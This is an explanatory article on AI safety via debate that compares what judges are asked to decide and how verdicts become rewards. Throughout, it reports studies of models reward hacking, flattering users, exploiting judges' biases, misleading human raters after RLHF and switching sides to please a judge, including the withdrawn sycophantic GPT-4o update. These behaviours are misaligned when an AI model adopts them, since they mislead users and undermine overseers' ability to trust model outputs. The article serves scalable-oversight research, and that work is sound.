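# Rewarding AI Debaters for Being Correct Rather Than Persuasive or Useful

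## How does AI debate work, and what can a debater be rewarded for?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their trainers cannot check without help. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict is their reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

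A judge may side with a debater because its answer is correct, because it argued well, or because its answer is the one the judge would most like to have. Training reinforces whichever of these won the verdict, so a designer has to decide what to ask the judge and how to convert the reply into reward.

### Training on answers that nobody can check

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and the reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict their judgments. RLHF therefore relies on the raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

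People can often judge how well an AI did a task even if they could not do it themselves. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Nobody could steer the robot's body by hand to demonstrate the movement, but anybody can see whether it landed. Human judgment is less reliable when the answer itself is too hard to judge.

In 2026, a team of mathematicians running a challenge called First Proof posted ten intermediate results from papers they had not yet released, and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first thought its model's proof of the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, some of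 the faulty AI proofs overstated results from the literature, and others contained a fatal error in the middle of a long calculation, where readers tend to miss it.

The volume of such work has grown since. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written preprints on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026), but someone has to read the arguments for the rest and judge whether they are correct.

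In these cases experts did find errors, though it took time and effort. Such slow checking is less practical in training, which needs scores for a very large number of answers. Missed errors also matter more there, because a wrong answer that scores well makes the model more likely to produce others like it. When a model learns to exploit systematic errors in the scoring instead of getting better at the task, researchers call it reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that scorers tend to overrate.

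The scorer is now often another AI model, since human time is expensive. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes language-model judges as a scalable proxy for human preference that is already used as a source of reward. Training a model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Kenton and colleagues think it natural for a developer to use its previous model to judge the next one. An AI judge can score far more answers than people can, but it also makes errors, and a model in training makes enough attempts to find them by chance.

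### The rules of the game

Debate is meant to help the judge by giving a second AI system a reason to point out what is wrong with the first one's answer. The simplest version of Irving and colleagues' game works as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
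5. Each debater's reward depends on its chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum.

The debaters learn by self-play, as did AlphaGo Zero, a program that improved at Go by playing against itself. One model can take both sides, which keeps the debaters about equally strong. Otherwise, a much stronger debater might get away with claims that its opponent could not refute. Each side starts against a weak opponent, and the task gets harder as that opponent improves. People can judge a sample of the debates. Developers then train a model to predict people's verdicts, and it can judge most of the remaining debates.

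Once the system is deployed, the game can stop after the second step, when the user has asked a question and the model has answered it. The model could still debate internally to strengthen its answer, but it doesn't have to, so debate is mostly a training method. It affects users by shaping the opening answers the model learns to give, and any flaw in the reward will show up in those answers, with nobody there to challenge them.

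The paper illustrates debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. A person who heard only that could not tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater gives up because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

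The judge has already been ready to decide twice, both times for poor reasons. Bali looked obviously right after Bob's first move because the judge had not thought of the passport. Alice's reply then made Alaska look right because the judge did not know about expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore do not let the debate end when the judge feels sure.

Each debater is also meant to follow a single line of argument and stand by it, rather than survey everything relevant, such as the beaches, the temperatures and the time of year. If Alice had responded to the Bali proposal by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense for training, where the aim is an opening answer that survives the best reply, though it seems harsh to people used to learning from each other as they talk. If the judge can rank any two destinations,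 Bob can beat any opening short of the best by naming a better destination, so Alice's only safe opening is the best one.

AI debate depends on the assumption that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI acknowledged that the assumption could fail if people turn out to be poor judges or believe whatever they want to believe.

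Later researchers have changed the format in ways that affect what a debater can be rewarded for. In the original game, both debaters pick their own answers, and neither has to defend a false one. Experimenters who want to measure how often the true answer wins usually assign sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. In another format, a proposer gives the only answer and a critic argues against it. Kenton and colleagues used this version for mathematics problems, with a single model trained in both roles.

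Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can question the consultant but must find the weak points alone. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to stand in for the ordinary RLHF signal, where a person also hears only one side. Any difference in results between debate and consultancy therefore gives some idea of what the opponent contributes.

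### "The most useful true thing"

The rules don't specify how the judge should pick a winner. Irving and colleagues say that this requires instructions in ordinary language, and they give this example: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Under this instruction, the judge must consider both truth and usefulness. The two are hard to separate in the vacation example, because someone who asks for the best place to go is asking what would be useful to know. The claims about the passport and the expedited service are factual, but they matter only because they affect what the traveller can do.

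The two tests can easily give different results in other cases. Suppose a man who is always late asks when the last train home leaves tonight. It leaves at 11:52 because of engineering works, but the timetable on the station wall, which the judge can see, gives 12:20.

- The correct answer is 11:52.
- The persuasive answer is 12:20, since a debater who gives it can point to the wall.
- The useful answer is arguably 11:30. It is false, but a habitual latecomer who believes it will catch his train.

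The third answer is tempting when a judge cannot tell whether the works notice or the wall is right. A judge who then asks which answer would serve the man best has a good reason to choose 11:30, because it gets the man home either way. The problem appears only when the man uses the answer for something else, such as telling a friend arriving at 11:45 that there is no point in running.

An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, whatever anybody thinks of it. It is persuasive if a given judge believes it at the end of a given debate, though a judge with different information might have believed another answer. Its usefulness depends on the purposes of the person asking. In training, however, the judge normally gives a verdict before anyone has acted on the answer, so the reward can only track how useful the answer seems to the judge, and a debater can influence that impression through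 persuasion. "Appeal" here means anything that draws a judge to an answer other than evidence that it is correct, including usefulness, agreeableness, confidence, length and style.

Read literally, the sample instruction has the judge rule out false answers and then rank the rest by usefulness. A judge who knew about the engineering works would rule out 12:20 and 11:30, leaving 11:52. But if the judge can't establish the truth and the opposing debater doesn't expose the false answers, the judge ranks all the answers by usefulness, and 11:30 wins. The instruction is therefore safest on questions the judge could have settled anyway, and it moves closer to rewarding usefulness alone on the hard questions debate was invented for.

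Sometimes the only correct answer is "Nobody can tell from the evidence available." The asker was rarely hoping for that answer, so a judge who ranks answers by usefulness will be inclined to prefer a confident guess. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance if it also successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. On the vacation question, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. But if the judge accepts ignorance too readily, "we cannot know" would win every time and debate would be pointless.

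Debate research continued to pair truth with usefulness after the original paper. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's debate research of late 2019 as a search for ways to get "correct and helpful answers" from experts. More recent experiments have tended to drop helpfulness. Carro and colleagues ask their judges which of two statements is correct, and Kenton and colleagues ask theirs to decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, even if the reasoning behind it is flawed.

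### The judge's question and the debater's pay

Two separate choices determine what a debater learns. The judging criterion is the question the judge is told to decide. The payoff rule sets each debater's reward based on the judge's verdict or a known right answer.

The original payoff rule is a win reward, which depends only on whether the judge sided with the debater. Irving and colleagues noted that this can encourage reckless play. A Go player who is behind will start a large and reckless fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little, and a debater who expects to lose might gamble on a misleading claim for the same reason. They suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other debater the negative of that score. Debaters would then have a reason to avoid gambles that lower their expected score.

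The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a graded rule that rewards debaters according to the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Under the project's strict criterion, a judge who thinks one side argued much better may still report 50-50 if that side has not shown that its answer must be right, in which case the better debater earns no reward.

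To get a graded reward, Kenton and colleagues ran the AI judge eight times on the same debate and gave the proposer the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. For comparison, they also trained a model without a judge, rewarding it with 1 when its final answer matched the answer key and 0 when it did not.

| Set-up | What the judge decides | How reward follows |
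|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Who said the most useful true thing | The winner gains what the loser loses |
| *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* | Which of two answers is correct, and with what confidence | Reward rises with the judge's confidence in the debater's side |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | Whether the proposer's final answer is correct | The proposer gets its share of eight votes, the critic the remainder |
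| Kenton and colleagues, comparison run | Nothing, as there is no judge | 1 for matching the answer key, otherwise 0 |

The judge's instruction and the debater's reward are separate decisions, so telling a judge to look for the truth does not ensure that the truth is rewarded. In the train question, a judge told to choose the more useful answer follows the instruction by picking 11:30. The criterion is at fault, and a designer can fix it by asking a different question. A judge told to choose the correct answer looks at the wall and picks 12:20. This time the criterion is right but the judge is wrong, and if debaters are rewarded for winning, the one who argued for 12:20 still gets the full reward. Rewording the instruction may not help much with that. It might take a better-informed judge, an opponent who produces the works notice, or a reward rule that doesn't depend only on the verdict.

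If debaters are rewarded for such errors often enough, they may learn to seek them out. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for this exploitation of a judge's prior beliefs and biases. It is a form of reward hacking in which the scorer is a judge listening to arguments.

### Paying for the truth itself

The natural remedy would be to reward the debater for being right, regardless of the judge's opinion. This requires a truth label, an answer already known to be correct. Mathematics problems with an answer key have one, and so do programs with a set of tests. Training on such labels without a judge is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Kenton and colleagues used it for their comparison run. They deliberately kept labels out of their main debate runs to imitate situations where none exist, and they remark that where labels do exist, one would simply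 train on them directly. A designer can also combine labels with a judge, for example by rewarding a critic when it persuades the judge to reach the verdict that the label shows to be correct.

Truth labels also have weaknesses. An answer key rewards a correct final answer even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that automatic checkers can be incomplete and accept work that does not do what was wanted. Even with a proof in Lean, mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and the significance of the result, as Mint notes in its account of the OpenAI preprints.

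When a question has no truth label, the reward can only be based on somebody's judgement of correctness. Irving and colleagues considered making debate less competitive by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a trainer could apply in advance, and two debaters rewarded together could settle on consistent but false statements. "Rewarding correctness" therefore means either asking the judge what is true and rewarding debaters according to the answer, or using a truth label on the questions that have one.

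Labels can still help indirectly, by training the judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a project in which human judges practise on questions with known answers and find out each time whether they were right. The plan is to train them this way across many checkable subjects, then have them judge debates in a subject where nobody can supply the answer. The speaker called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over.

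## Why would a judge prefer a pleasing or useful answer to a correct one?

A judge who has practised on questions with known answers will still get some later ones wrong. How much these mistakes harm training depends largely on whether they consistently favour one kind of answer, because a model can learn to give that kind of answer.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Random error comes from things that vary between verdicts, such as a lapse of attention. If five judges each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. Systematic error comes from something the judges share, such as a tendency to be misled by the same question. If each judge has only a 40% chance of answering that question correctly, the majority of 101 judges will be right about 2% of the time, which is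 much worse than asking one judge.

Training also magnifies a shared lean. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a training algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. The algorithm converts each score r into an "advantage":

advantage = (r − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores + ε)

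Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the judge cannot tell which of four answers is correct. It gives them all 0.50, then adds 0.02 to the two that agree with the user. The average is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the agreeable answers get an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. A bonus of 0.20 would produce the same advantages, because nothing else separates the answers. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies random noise in the scores, but the noise favours a different kind of answer each time, so its effects roughly cancel over thousands of prompts. On questions the judge can check, correctness accounts for most of the spread in scores, and a small bonus has little effect.

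Replacing human judges with a model trained on their verdicts doesn't remove their bias toward pleasing or useful answers. Irving and colleagues note that a model trained on labels can improve on them only by removing "unsystematic errors". It will correct for lapses of attention but keep any biases the judges share.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several likely sources of systematic error in human ratings, including prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. It proposes research on combining several raters' judgments, which helps if the raters make different mistakes, and on giving more weight to confident raters, which helps if they are right more often than the others.

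Asking one AI judge repeatedly is a weaker form of pooling, since every vote comes from the same model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge arguments on 145 moral and opinion questions. When different debaters argued the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time. They suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, though one side may also have been easier to argue. Either way, more votes from this judge would mostly have repeated the same opinion.

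### Holding on to a belief

Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. The judge may show belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs instead of by whether the reasoning holds. Debate may be vulnerable to this bias because each debate follows a single line of argument, and Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In the train example, Bob could describe the works notice accurately and still lose if the judge is sure that a rail company would never leave a wrong timetable on its own wall.

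Figures in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) show how much a debater could gain from this. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge called a claim true or false, discussed it with GPT-4o over three rounds, and then judged it again. The claims came from a set of 121, and included the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers had a verified answer for every claim, but the judges could not look at any sources.

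In the consultancy sessions, a single GPT-4o consultant argued for a side chosen at random, with instructions to put winning ahead of honesty. The table below, calculated from the results, gives the share of sessions in which the judge sided with the consultant.

| | Judge agreed with the consultant at the start | Judge disagreed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's side was correct | 89.6% | 74.7% |
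| Consultant's side was wrong | 81.1% | 50.7% |

If consultants were rewarded for winning, having a judge who already agreed with them would be worth about 15 points to a correct consultant and 30 to a wrong one. A wrong consultant who confirmed the judge's belief also won more often than a correct one who challenged it. This comparison is imperfect, because the claims judges got wrong at first may differ from the ones they got right. But judges didn't always believe what they wanted to hear. Wrong consultants persuaded about half of the initially correct judges to change their answers.

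Irving and colleagues propose five remedies for belief bias:

1. Take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.
2. Find out who judges well and give those people more weight.
3. Change the situation or the instructions.
4. Work out which questions people cannot judge reliably.
5. Teach people to judge better, or let them practise.

A vote may work when people disagree, since a mixed panel's biases can offset each other, but it won't correct a misconception that nearly everyone holds. The second remedy, choosing good judges, depends on how the designer identifies them. Irving and colleagues suggest comparing each person with the majority, which would penalise a judge who recognises a common mistake. They also suggest independent tests, and cite psychological research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias.

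The cited evidence for the third approach is mixed. Instructions that direct people towards knowledge instead of belief have raised scores on science tests, but studies disagree about whether time pressure makes belief bias worse. The fourth approach leaves the bias in place but lets the designer avoid relying on verdicts that the bias has probably affected. Skill gained through practice would still have to carry over to subjects without known answers.

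Irving and colleagues also expect the best debating strategies to include attempts to influence the judge's belief bias. These attempts would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would do harm otherwise.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can exploit belief bias only if it has some idea of what the judge believes, and users often say what they think. Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with someone who is wrong.

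Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a cause of sycophancy in the data used for RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those differences. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

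Agreement is often the right response, however, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded the user's claim as well as the reply in three sets of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but the margins were small. They were 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

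There were exceptions. When users made false claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These mixed results make it hard to attribute sycophancy to a general human preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead that people reward agreement with users who are right, and the model learns to agree with users in general.

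Instructions can give AI judges the same bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of rules and, for comparison, on rules that favoured the opposite value.

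After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the comparison models. The gap was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. Twenty values picked at random produced gaps in both directions, so the danger seems to come from particular grading rules. The experiment used only one small model.

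Other tests measure how often finished models give in to users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that a plain statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. This could matter for AI judges too, since debaters also open by stating that the answer is X, but the test only covered models answering users.

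Models are more likely to agree with a user when they know more about that user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A designer might therefore want to keep debaters from learning who will judge them.

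OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings had probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

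OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It had no specific test for sycophancy. The trial relied partly on users' approval of the replies, which the new reward also used, so an update that made the model too agreeable was likely to do well. A debate-trained model could pass in the same way if its developers tested it only by asking judges which answers they preferred.

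### A plan is easier to like than "we do not know"

A judge can prefer a wrong answer because it seems more useful, even when the judge has no opinion to flatter. Suppose a woman asks two debaters why her boiler has started to knock. One says the pump is failing and she should order a new one today and fit it on Saturday. The other says several faults make this noise and nobody can tell which it is without opening the casing.

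If the second debater is right, the first is guessing. But only the first has given her something to do on Saturday, so a judge who asks which answer is more useful may well choose the first answer. She will pay for the wrong pump only after the reward has been given, so the mistake can't affect it. A model trained this way learns to name a fault even when it is guessing. Guessing is least risky when nobody can identify the real fault, because no opponent can then win by naming it.

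Irving and colleagues want a debater who justifiably admits ignorance to win, and they describe a case in which a judge could test such an admission. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are discussing who would win a board game from a certain position, and Alice says the game would last too long to settle within a debate of 100 moves. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has shown that the question was too deep for the debate.

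Such a test is much harder to set up for the boiler. Irving and colleagues also observe that designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely. When a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out, the debater's answer looks like any other confident answer.

The preference data offer only indirect evidence on this. The margin for agreeable replies was largest in the dataset where annotators had to imagine that they had written the request and pick the more helpful reply. This fits the idea that asking about helpfulness leads people to weigh qualities other than correctness, but the datasets also differed in their users, claims and replies. In that dataset, the margin fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes, as it might if people cared more about correction when a mistake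 would be serious. In Chatbot Arena, however, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. A direct test would ask judges to choose between a confident guess and a well-argued "nobody can tell" on questions where the second was correct.

### Length, confidence and the last word

Judges who cannot follow an argument may still notice how it sounds. AISI says that non-experts can judge how much to trust an expert's message from its tone, confidence and crispness. This is reasonable with people, since those who know a subject often talk about it more crisply than those who don't. It becomes less reliable once a model is rewarded for these features, because the model can learn to produce them without learning the subject.

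Sharma and colleagues tested how well convincing but false responses compete with truthful ones. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They then compared responses using a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like. Anthropic had used the same model to train Claude 2.

The preference model chose a persuasive reply that endorsed the user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually won, but the false reply won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The corrections with explanations were also longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of explanation from that of length. The false replies also had an advantage over the human-written bare corrections, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096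 attempts with the help of a preference model. This selection made the test severe, though training also involves a great many attempts.

Sharma and colleagues also showed the false replies and the explained corrections to crowd-workers, who did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no stake in the user's view, so wanting to hear it confirmed can't explain all of their errors, and some of the false replies must have been convincing.

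Ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports 150 hours of tests in which people evaluated a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. A developer who looked only at the ratings could have mistaken some of this increase for an improvement in the model.

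AI judges respond to surface features too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for those that led an AI judge to favour sycophantic replies. Of the 50 strongest cases, 76% involved a preference for overconfidence. This result shows that an AI judge can reward overconfidence, but it gives little idea of how often one does, because the search was for bad cases.

The order of speaking can also affect the verdict. In some of the debates Carro and colleagues ran in their 2025 experiments, the second debater could read the first one's statement before replying. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since the second debater gets an extra chance to answer objections. But the first debater can't answer the second's closing statement, and a reward for correctness shouldn't depend on who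 spoke last.

Asking a judge to pick the better-written argument could create a different problem. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own earlier opinion. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against that opinion as clearer and more relevant, even though debaters had won more often when defending their earlier opinions. This suggests that the quality of the writing is a poor guide to what a debater would say if it were free to choose. It doesn't measure a preference for falsehood, because the questions had no correct answers.

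The effect of authority is harder to assess from these experiments. Rahman and colleagues let GPT-4o quote both reliable pages and misinformation, and the judges could not open either, so to them a citation was mostly a sign that somebody else agreed. The researchers didn't measure how much citations alone changed the verdicts.

### Does an opponent correct the bias?

Most of this evidence comes from settings where nobody argued back. Rahman and colleagues also had two GPT-4o debaters take opposite sides of COVID-19 claims. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

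Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both groups of judges. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the gap between the two groups arose because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

The opponent was better at protecting correct beliefs than at changing firmly held wrong ones. Among judges who started out correct and at least 70% confident, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Among those who started out equally confident but wrong, 33.3% corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that may also be due to chance. In the debates, two-thirds of this group stayed wrong even though they had heard the correct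 side argued in full.

The comparison with consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Part of debate's advantage may therefore be due to the judges' selection and practice. This affects the judges' improvement from before to after each debate less, though other judges might have improved less.

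Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges told to adopt the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate. But in the debate sessions they agreed with the people they were imitating only about 66% of the time, and judges with the same accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their answers were unrelated. The AI judges seem to have been more accurate than the participants but to have shared little of the human bias that debate was supposed to correct.

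The researchers used only AI judges for another 184 climate claims. Debate again made the verdicts depend less on whether a single adviser happened to be right, although which side spoke first still affected GPT-4o's verdicts. Since 146 of the claims were true, a judge who always answered "true" would have scored 79%. These results provide little evidence about whether debate can change the mind of a person with strong views on climate change.

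The researchers also assigned the sides in the COVID-19 debates, so one debater always had to argue for the truth. The original game lacks this safeguard. Carro and colleagues instead let one debater choose its side after describing a judge whose views conflicted with the model's earlier answer. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. They had not been trained to win, and such training could make them switch more often. Under the original rules, both debaters could even open with what the judge already believes. Neither would then have a reason to argue for the correct answer unless it expected to change the judge's mind.

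## What should the judge be asked to decide?

A designer can choose the question a judge has to settle, even if they cannot stop the judge from favouring pleasing answers. Debaters will adapt to whatever wins under that question. Irving and colleagues expect the judge's instructions to matter a great deal when debaters play well but not perfectly. They think much depends on how strongly the judge values a better argument over having flaws pointed out.

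### Five questions about a glass of water

Barnes and colleagues tested their debate rules on short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters must say whether the water level will fall, rise or stay the same when the ice melts. Suppose a woman asks this about a glass on her wooden table, full to the brim. Alice says the level will stay the same. Bob says it will rise and spill over, so she should put a saucer under the glass.

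Alice is right. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, so when it melts, the water exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so losing it makes no difference.

If the judge has to say which answer is more useful, Bob has a good chance of winning, because using a saucer takes almost no effort and protects the table if he turns out to be right. Debaters judged this way learn to recommend easy precautions and to make dangers sound likely enough to justify them. Barnes and colleagues make a similar point about a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to do the work of getting them right.

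If the judge is asked which answer is correct, the saucer no longer matters. Debaters gain by producing evidence about the water level, provided the judge can follow it. A judge who can't follow it may rely on the feeling that melting ice adds water to the glass, and Bob then gains by agreeing with that feeling.

A judge could instead decide who argued better, as in a school debating contest. Debaters then learn to be fluent and to control the conversation. In the early, unstructured debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the debater with the wrong answer often ignored requests to focus on one part of the argument, or pretended not to understand them. When asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, one debater asked what uneven density meant and then questioned the other side. A judge marking debating skill might count that as a strong reply.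 Still, a judge using this criterion can reward a good argument for a conclusion they already believed, which they can't do by voting on the answer alone.

Another possible rule is that the first debater to say something false loses. In practice, the judge has to recognise the statement as false, perhaps with the opponent's help. This rule makes debaters careful, but also brief. If the judge can't tell that "it will spill" is false, Bob can say only that, while Alice risks losing with every sentence of her explanation. Bob can also mislead without saying anything false. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Bob might point out that some of the ice is above the waterline and that all of it will end up as water in the glass, but leave out that ice shrinks as it melts.

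Finally, the judge could decide whether the answer is right, whatever the reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues ask their judges to do. Alice can then win by saying the level stays the same, even if she wrongly explains that the bubble holds the ice up. She has an incentive to find the right answer, but none to explain it properly unless doing so helps convince the judge.

### The trouble with voting for the likelier answer

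In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that asking which answer is correct, which seems the obvious choice of these five, could train debaters badly even with a perfectly honest judge. He had in mind a judge who hears both sides and then votes for whichever answer seems more likely to be true.

His example was adding up a list of numbers. Imagine that people can add two numbers but no more, and want AI systems to add long lists for them. Take the list 12, 9, 14, 15, 11, 8, 13, 9, which comes to 91. Here is how debate ought to catch a debater who says 92:

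1. The debater has to say what each half of the list comes to. It gives 50 for the first half, which is correct, and 42 for the second. The judge can check that 50 and 42 make 92.
2. The opponent challenges the 42. The debater splits that half again, into 19 and 23.
3. The opponent challenges the 23, which covers only two numbers. The judge adds 13 and 9 and gets 22.

Each challenge halves the part of the list where the error could be, so a list of 1,024 numbers would need only nine challenges. The judge never adds more than two numbers at a time.

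Early in training, though, neither debater can do this. Their subtotals are often wrong, and so are their complaints about each other's subtotals, so an honest judge gives both little weight. A debater that tries splitting the list gains almost nothing. Catching the opponent in an error doesn't help much either, because when both debaters are bad at adding, one debater's mistake is weak evidence that the other is right. Demski saw the same problem in school debates. If the judges voted for the side they believed, they would usually fail to reward good arguments, since few arguments on a familiar topic change anybody's mind.

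Late in training, the difficulty depends on how much the judge trusts the debaters. A distrustful judge sees many unproven subtotals and only one or two checked sums, which is too little to establish the total. A trusting judge believes whoever answers first, since that debater can take the true answer and leave the other to defend a false one. The second debater's objections then look like lies, and even a proven error may look like a slip that doesn't affect the total, so the first debater doesn't need to show its working. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see the argument for it.

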